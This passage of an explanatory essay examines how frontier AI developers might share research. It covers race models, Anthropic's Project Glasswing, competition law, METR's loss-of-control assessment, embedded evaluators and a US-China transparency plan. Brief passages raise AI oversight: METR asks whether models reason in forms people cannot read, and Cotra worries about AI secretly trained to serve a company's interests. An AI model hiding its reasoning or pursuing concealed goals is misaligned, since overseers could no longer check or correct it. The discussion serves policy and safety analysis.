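The models also differ in what happens to the developer that comes second. The older one has a single winner, and losing to a rival can be as bad as a disaster. In the newer one, both developers keep earning money as long as they avoid a disaster, so each has something to gain from a truce. Armstrong and colleagues saw part of this, noting that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust developers need for any agreement to slow down.

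The newer model seems closer to the situation in 2026. Developers release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely, so they have many chances to respond. In the older model, the harm comes from developers discovering that they are close together, which they already know. They know much less about whether a rival is using a far stronger system internally. On balance, revealing internal capability probably helps, provided that developers want to slow down and will act on what they learn. The older model would become more relevant near the end of a race that only one developer could win.

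### Learning how good a rival is without learning how it got there

A developer can reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it made them. OpenAI's perplexity figures showed competitors how good its models were, but not how to train a better one. Competitors who read a paper on a training method learn the method, though they may not find out how strong the author's best model is.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities moves the developers down the table, from knowing only their own strength to knowing everyone's. Sharing findings makes them more alike, which amounts to a smaller µ. If two developers with e = 1 know everything about each other, cutting µ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This is Bostrom's argument about shrinking leads in mathematical form. Adding three more developers and leaving µ at 2 has about the same effect.

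The truce in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* requires each developer to see how far the other has got, but neither has to share its methods. A developer that wanted to support a slowdown could therefore publish measurements of its progress and keep its capability findings secret.

Still, competitors may speed up just because they learn that someone is ahead, a kind of danger Bostrom called an idea hazard. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI says it launched an effort to solve the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

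In Ding's model, the same reasoning applies to safety warnings. A developer finds that its AI system has a dangerous capability and publishes proof of the danger without revealing the method. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, but a competitor infers from it that the developer is probably well advanced, and may speed up its own research in response. Developers with valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

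In Ding's numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings, yet the warnings slightly reduce the overall risk of an accident. If someone pays developers much more for each warning, they publish more, but the competitor speeds up every time and the risk rises. Without such payments, a developer in the model warns only when the protection outweighs the extra danger, because it would suffer from an accident too. This is somewhat reassuring about voluntary warnings, though a real developer might care more about its own customers than about everyone else at risk.

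### How much faster developers go when they race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race with a model of a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, uses a fixed 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

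A model in use creates some danger each month, and training a stronger one creates more. Safety research reduces both dangers, for later models as well as current ones. In the baseline, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Developers who go more slowly know more about safety when they reach each stage, but they also spend longer there. Delay is worthwhile if the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra time adds to it.

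Gan measures danger by adding up the rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A total of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls if everyone takes a month longer. Developers slow down until V has fallen to a "hurdle", the smallest reduction in danger for which they will accept another month's delay. The hurdles are:

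Racing: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Common rule: V = r

The symbols mean:

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. It measures how much a payoff loses in value for each month a developer has to wait for it.
- κ is how much a head start helps, here 0.075. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5.
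- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, here 0.5.

To derive the racing hurdle, suppose one developer speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. It gains r from getting its payoff sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance at the prize. If every developer did this, H would rise by V, but one developer alone raises it by only V/N. The developer therefore keeps speeding up until V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

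A common rule sets the same research share for everyone, so nobody gains on anyone else and the prize drops out of the calculation. The rule also counts all of the added danger, not just a third of it. The result is V = r.

With the baseline numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month for racing developers (3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5) and 0.25% under a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, racing developers would refuse another month unless it cut that chance by about two percentage points. Under a common rule, they would accept a month that cut it by less than a tenth of a point.

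| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost completely halts capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because the developers' total compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research.

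One developer can't achieve much of this alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, the other developers, free to respond, cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would bring. The common rule also serves only the developers' joint interests. Gan leaves out customers' benefits from faster progress and the losses a catastrophe would cause to everyone else, so society might prefer a different pace.

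### If everyone published everything at once

Gan's most surprising result is that publishing capability findings could slow the race. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, even though each still chose its own research share.

One reason is that a developer's discovery would move its competitors forward as much as itself, so nobody could get ahead and each would have a one-in-three chance at the prize however hard it worked.

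The other reason is that sharing raises the danger a developer must add to finish a month earlier. Suppose that if all three developers sped up together, they would finish a month earlier and add 3 units of danger. When findings are private, a developer that speeds up alone finishes a month earlier and adds 1 unit. When findings are shared, its extra research still adds 1 unit but brings everyone forward by only a third of a month. Finishing a full month earlier therefore adds 3 units, just as it would under a common rule, and the hurdle is V = r. Developers slow down here because they lose much of their incentive to do research, a loss that is usually an argument against compulsory publication.

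This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expected openness to make the race more dangerous, but the two have different degrees of openness in mind. Bostrom worried about a race in which developers share enough to stay close, but one of them can still pull ahead at the end. In Gan's ideal case, nobody can pull ahead at any point. Gan's developers also start out even, so the model can't show what happens when publication removes a careful leader's safety margin.

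Real publication falls short of the ideal in three ways that Gan identifies:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. With κ = 0.075, a six-month head start multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.6. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers for that long.
- **Private research.** If developers publish some findings and keep others, they can still win by working harder on the ones they keep. They would have most reason to keep the best.
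- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach developers in other countries, which may not publish anything in return. The model leaves them out. States can sometimes trade findings for restraint, an idea that Stafford and Trager explore in *The IAEA Solution*.

Unequal compute is another problem. Gan assumes that all developers have the same amount, so sharing their findings is enough to keep them level. In reality, developers with more chips get more out of the same published methods, so some of the reward for speed would remain even if everyone published everything immediately.

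The result also depends on everyone taking part. A developer that published all its capability findings while its competitors published nothing would help them catch up and learn nothing in return. The race would continue, and it would probably become more dangerous if the open developer had been the most careful. Gan's result therefore gives no support to one developer publishing capability findings alone, and only limited support to a rule that developers could evade.

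### How better safety research can speed up the race

In Gan's model, when each month of safety research produces more knowledge, capability research becomes less dangerous and developers do more of it, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the developers kept spending half their compute on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%, so they lose 3 of the 12 percentage points of possible reduction. Across the improvements Gan tested, up to a doubling of productivity, they lose between 26% and 34% of the possible reduction.

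More safety research has a similar effect. If every developer used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, racing developers would increase their capability research to use all of the remaining 75%, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54%.

Gan doesn't model the publication of safety findings, so any conclusion about it is an inference. If publishing a safety method helps every developer as more productive safety research does, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the expected benefit should remain after developers respond. Publication would still be well worth it, but anyone who assumes that developers won't change their behaviour will overestimate the benefit.

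The loss could be larger. A safety method that also adds capability, as RLHF did, would speed up development directly, which the 26–34% doesn't include. Customers might also demand faster releases once they believed that models were safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that, in some races between states, extra risk-taking can weaken or even reverse the benefit of a safety improvement.

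A shared speed limit, however, would preserve most of the benefit of being careful. When safety research becomes 25% more productive under such a limit, developers speed up slightly, from 0.06% to 0.22% research, but the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Publishing safety findings therefore works better with a speed limit than alone.

### Which of these numbers to trust

The figures for racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then chose κ so that the model would produce that share. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would achieve if a race had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

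The estimates change when the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 6% |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% | 4% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 75% | 4% |
| Takeoff takes 9 months at full speed, κ unchanged | 77% | 10% |

A common rule makes takeoff much safer in all four cases, but the improvement varies widely. If takeoff at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the rule lengthens it to 84 months.

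If the risk of a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the 50% share, because the danger is so small that they would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize for being early. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't rule out the baseline, because they don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier than average. But a reader who puts the risk of a full-speed takeoff at 10% has no reason to accept the 8.3% or the 69 months. The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months.

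The share of the problem that comes from the prize is also uncertain. In the baseline, removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already took full account of the danger they created, removing the prize would close only 39% of the original gap. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the result about complete publication, because complete publication removes both causes of racing. It matters more for partial publication, which may weaken the prize without making each developer bear the full danger of its own research.

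The publication result doesn't depend on the 75% either, since V = r follows from the structure of the model. But publication slows developers only if delay makes AI safer, which in Gan's model requires safety knowledge to grow over time. Without that growth, a longer takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither a common rule nor complete publication would give developers a reason to slow down.

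## Sharing with some and not with all

A developer can also share a finding with a chosen group and keep it from everyone else, which makes it a club good. The right group depends on the danger. A developer worried about misuse should tell people who can build a defence, while one worried about competition should tell people who don't compete with it, such as outside evaluators. Everyone outside the group still loses something, and somebody has to choose its members.

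### Defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that could use it to repair their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

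This model produces findings, although it isn't one itself. It discovers software flaws that the makers didn't know about. Anthropic first tells the program's maintainers, then follows the industry custom of publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Knowledge of the flaw is therefore a club good for a few months before it becomes a public good. People outside the club also benefit, because anyone who installs the patch gets safer software.

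For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the description existed in April. A developer could register other withheld findings, such as studies of jobs, in the same way. That wouldn't force it to publish them, but if it registered them all, outsiders could count how many it was holding back.

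In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. There, finding flaws turned out to be the easy part:

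| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
| --- | --- |
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some on the model's rating alone | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to fix them. Meanwhile, companies had used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

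In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders may not have long. Anthropic expected its open-source scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to fix them, and to finish within 12 months they would have to patch about 325 a month. Letting more organisations search for flaws wouldn't help with this backlog, but paying people to write and check patches would. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards that work.

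### The banks that had to wait

JPMorganChase had the model from the start, and so did Bank of America, according to a source quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). In late April another source told Reuters that European banks might get it within days. In May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) described them as still waiting. The government adviser Harriet Rees told Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that even in mid-July only a few banks in Britain had access, mostly the British arms of American lenders.

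Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* describes the European Union's worry that American firms would learn of weaknesses first and leave others exposed. The worry is reasonable, because hackers have a reason to attack European banks if they know that only American banks have repaired their systems. The danger is smaller for software that all banks buy from the same supplier, because one patch protects everyone. It is greatest for systems that a bank wrote itself, since nobody else will look for the flaws in them.

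Some of those without access to Mythos did not object to the limits. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. A bank that wants the model may also prefer that few others have it.

Each new member also adds a chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of letting the model reach an attacker. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. But it wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools, and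 with that many members, a leak would be almost certain at the same 0.1% rate.

Anthropic has given different people different amounts of access, much as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, in which Anthropic's safeguards block fewer requests than for ordinary users. The Linux Foundation had argued for wide access from the start, warning in *Introducing Project Glasswing* against leaving the best security tools to the few organisations with enough money and staff.

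At first, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. The US government then restricted access to the model, and at the end of June Anthropic said it had permission to release it to trusted American organisations. By mid-July it had begun to supply a newer version, Mythos 5, to organisations abroad, in coordination with the government. A British bank therefore depended for access on a company and a government that British voters do not control.

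Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system and is chaired by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. A briefing can help regulators anticipate the kinds of attack to expect, but it doesn't identify the flaws in a particular bank's software. In July, Bailey was still calling for international coordination, arguing that no country can isolate itself from systems that cross borders.

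Glasswing is a good answer to the misuse objection for software that somebody can repair quickly. Its main weakness is how its members were chosen. A public rule, such as giving priority to whoever protects the most people, would have been easier to defend than a list drawn up by one company and then restricted by one government. Anthropic partly followed such a rule in June, when it estimated that an attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

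### Between companies

Developers have their own club, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members voluntarily share information with one another. Felstead found very few public details of how this works, so outsiders can't tell how many useful warnings, if any, the members have exchanged.

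A private exchange lets developers warn one another about an attack without telling attackers how it works. It does less to answer the objection that sharing helps competitors, because the recipients are the sender's rivals. It also leaves out developers that never joined. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't on Felstead's list, and if safety depends on the least careful developer, the exchange may be missing the companies that most need its advice.

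#### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide a market or limit output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead thinks most safety work, including joint tests and incident reports, would probably survive that weighing. The risk grows if the companies also share prices or release dates, or if one company can use another's unreleased model and infer its commercial plans.

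An agreement to slow down carries more legal risk, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead examines four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a safety test. A developer that pauses on its own runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. Developers that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk. Each developer could instead promise a shared auditor that it will pause when any developer's model fails. This may be easier to defend, but it still makes one company's output depend on another's test result. Only a legal requirement to pause would remove the risk.

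This matters for the truces in the last section. Developers could probably let an evaluator measure their internal progress without breaking the law, but a private agreement to act on the measurements might be illegal. Gan's common rule would be safest as a law.

By the same reasoning, publishing a safety method as a public good may be legally simpler than exchanging it privately as a club good. A developer that publishes on its own initiative makes no agreement with its rivals, so it has less to worry about under competition law.

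Much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about what antitrust law allows. American regulators issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Private companies can sue as well as the government, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damage it caused. A law on joint research can limit the payment to the actual damage. If a court found that a collaboration had cost customers $200 million, that protection would reduce the bill from $600 million to $200 million, which is still a lot to risk to help a competitor.

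Felstead favours an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The exemption would protect exchanges meant to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of advanced AI. That seems sensible as long as it defines "risk" narrowly, because a company could otherwise describe almost any conversation with a competitor as safety work.

Changing the law wouldn't solve everything. Cotra reported that private exchange has proved very difficult, and blamed social awkwardness as well as legal worries. Employees of competing companies may not want to describe their failures to each other even if a lawyer says they can.

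The clearest success of selective sharing was partly public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results. Felstead notes that they tested only models already on the market. By then it was too late for either company to help the other avoid a bad release.

### How METR assessed four developers

A developer can show an outside evaluator things that it wouldn't show a rival, because the evaluator doesn't sell AI models. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that people lose control of AI systems at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the project, METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about what the models could do and how the company controlled them. METR also wrote a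 private report for each company.

Cotra, who ran the project, has described how METR got the information:

1. METR worked out in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, and wrote questions that would supply each part of it.
2. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, for example, and all four companies said that theirs didn't. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail.
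3. The companies' contacts passed the answers to senior staff, lawyers and communications teams, who produced an official response.
4. The companies chose what to redact. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information.
5. METR then discussed the remaining material with a wider range of experts, who raised many considerations it hadn't thought of.

The companies understandably refused open-ended questions, because a full account of a training process would be valuable to a competitor. But a questionnaire can only uncover problems that its designers already suspect. If a developer had an unusual training practice that made its models harder to control, METR might never have thought to ask about it. Outside experts might have, but they joined the discussion after METR had collected most of its evidence.

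The access was still useful. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The project also assessed whole companies, and METR thinks it could repeat such assessments periodically instead of waiting for each new model's public release. This is an important improvement because an unreleased model can cause trouble while a company uses or tests it.

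METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer could still prevent a future assessment by declining to take part.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed going further. His "embedded evaluators" would work inside a developer permanently, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. An evaluator who sees the daily work could notice an unusual practice without first thinking to ask about it, which would address the main weakness of METR's questionnaire.

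Amodei compared the idea to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority and has legal powers, whereas a company that invites an evaluator in can usually set the terms. Amodei called on governments to require other developers to do the same, which would strengthen evaluators' position.

The terms for publishing matter most to the public. Amodei promised that outside evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later.

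A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this continued until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets, either in a report or by taking them to a rival. Anthropic told Reuters evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and the evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

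A company that must approve an evaluator's whole report can block its conclusion about whether the model is safe. If the company only removes secrets, such as the settings of a training run, readers can still learn that conclusion. OpenAI's stated terms are closer to what the public needs, provided that "confidential" doesn't come to include anything embarrassing. Anthropic's terms for new firms are hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, even if they are temporary, because new firms are the least able to insist on their independence.

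Some of the other ideas under discussion would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation. One is to have company staff accompany the evaluators, but employees may speak less freely about a problem when a colleague is listening. The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. That would make leaks less likely, but it would prevent one team from comparing several companies side by side, as METR did with four.

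Paying evaluators raises a similar problem. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Faculty for the work, though it has said such evaluation shouldn't be funded this way. If a fund collected money from all the developers and chose the evaluators, a company at least couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

Embedded evaluators answer the objection from competition better than the other arrangements do. For example, they could confirm that a rival was keeping to a slowdown without telling anyone how it trains its models. The public has to trust people it can't easily check, which is reasonable when the secret is a training method but not when it is the evaluator's conclusion.

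### Between rival states

Rival states can't appeal to the same courts, as two companies in one country can, and each may see the other's weakness as an advantage. Even so, each can benefit from making the other safer.

During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had good locks too, since an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch might have killed millions of them. Jeffrey Ding observes in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that the two countries cooperated on nuclear safety and security despite their rivalry.

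The case is encouraging, but such help has limits. A country can explain the principle of a lock without revealing much about its weapons, but to help fit an advanced lock to a particular warhead, its engineers would need to discuss how that warhead works. The United States was later unwilling to share such technology with China and Pakistan.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the nuclear example to AI and concludes that American and Chinese experts should get to know one another early, because those relationships can make cooperation possible later. It also warns that American help with AI safety might make Chinese systems more powerful, and suggests that discussing how to manage risks and report incidents may be wiser than sharing technical methods.

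Suppose an accident with a rival's AI would do 100 units of harm to a country, and a safety method would reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. Giving the rival the method would spare the country 4 units of expected harm. But the method might also harm the country by making the rival's AI stronger. The country should still share it if that harm is 3 units, but not if it is 5. The calculation is harder in practice than it was for nuclear locks, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

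#### Areas of mutual interest

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares the risks of cooperation in four areas of safety research. It concludes that shared protocols and verification methods, which let each side check that the other is keeping an agreement, may be suitable for cooperation. Joint testing can be riskier. If two countries jointly test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, each may reveal what it knows about such weapons.

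*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. It uses the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards, because a crash makes passengers afraid of flying in general.

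The document's first example is a risk threshold, a test result that should make a developer stop or add safeguards. Rival developers can agree on a threshold without sharing everything behind it. They might decide that no company should release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while each keeps its own test questions secret.

When the scientists met again in May 2026, they still thought research on managing AI's risks was often an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They also recommended work on hardware that could prove a company or state was keeping a commitment without exposing its secrets. Such hardware would be especially useful to states that want to slow down together but don't trust each other's inspectors.

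Most of the research that rivals can safely share with each other could be public. If the United States is willing to tell China how to report AI incidents, it has little reason to keep the advice from Brazil or Kenya. Restricting protocols and thresholds to two governments would exclude many countries without protecting anyone. Keeping shared research secret makes more sense when both governments fear a third party, for instance if they exchange details of an attack that terrorists might copy.

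### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's starting numbers, proposed much more openness. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners. To make this work, they would make almost all AI research public, including training code, model designs and measurements of how models improve with scale. If one side disliked something the other was doing, the two could discuss it and perhaps ban it.

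Readers could also test the research. Cotra explains that anyone could run any experiment that an AI researcher could, including experiments that train an existing model further. Even the researchers would run their experiments without being able to see or copy the model weights. Customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would also stay private, but almost every finding would be a public good.

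Cotra welcomes the idea largely because of METR's experience with the questionnaire. Outside scientists would no longer have to explain in advance why they needed each piece of information. They could follow up on anything surprising and discuss it with anyone from the first day. Cotra expects this to speed up the scientific debate and make it easier to agree on which practices are dangerous.

Sharing research with everyone would also make rules easier to enforce. At present, regulators have to describe a forbidden practice precisely, because a company can exploit any gap in the wording and outsiders may not notice. If everyone could see the research, regulators could state a general principle instead, and researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and the motive to point out violations.

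Cotra's other reason is that governments and armies may come to depend on AI systems that a company has secretly trained to serve its own interests. This would be much harder if everyone could see how the company had trained them.

Cotra admits that full transparency would have enormous drawbacks. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up nearly all their intellectual property, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Still, Cotra argues that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the AI systems that will soon have great power over them.

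Having to publish everything might also slow developers down, as in Gan's model. Plan A adds joint regulation, so it doesn't rely on that effect alone. But if the agreement between the two countries collapsed after a year, everyone would keep the published methods, and a new race would begin with the competitors much closer together.

Plan A is weaker against misuse. Guarding the weights stops a criminal from copying a finished model, but the criminal could still learn from the published research how to train another. At first, few people could afford to. If training a dangerous model cost $1 billion and better methods and chips cut the cost by two thirds every year, it would cost $37 million after three years and about $4 million after five. Governments would therefore have to control access to large amounts of computing power for as long as the danger lasted, or build defences before the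 cost fell that far.

Someone would also have to decide who could run experiments. Computing time, unlike a paper, can't be used by everyone at once, and the best-funded laboratories already want more of it than they can get. Without a fair way to share it, everyone would be free to run any experiment, but most people would wait a very long time for their turn.
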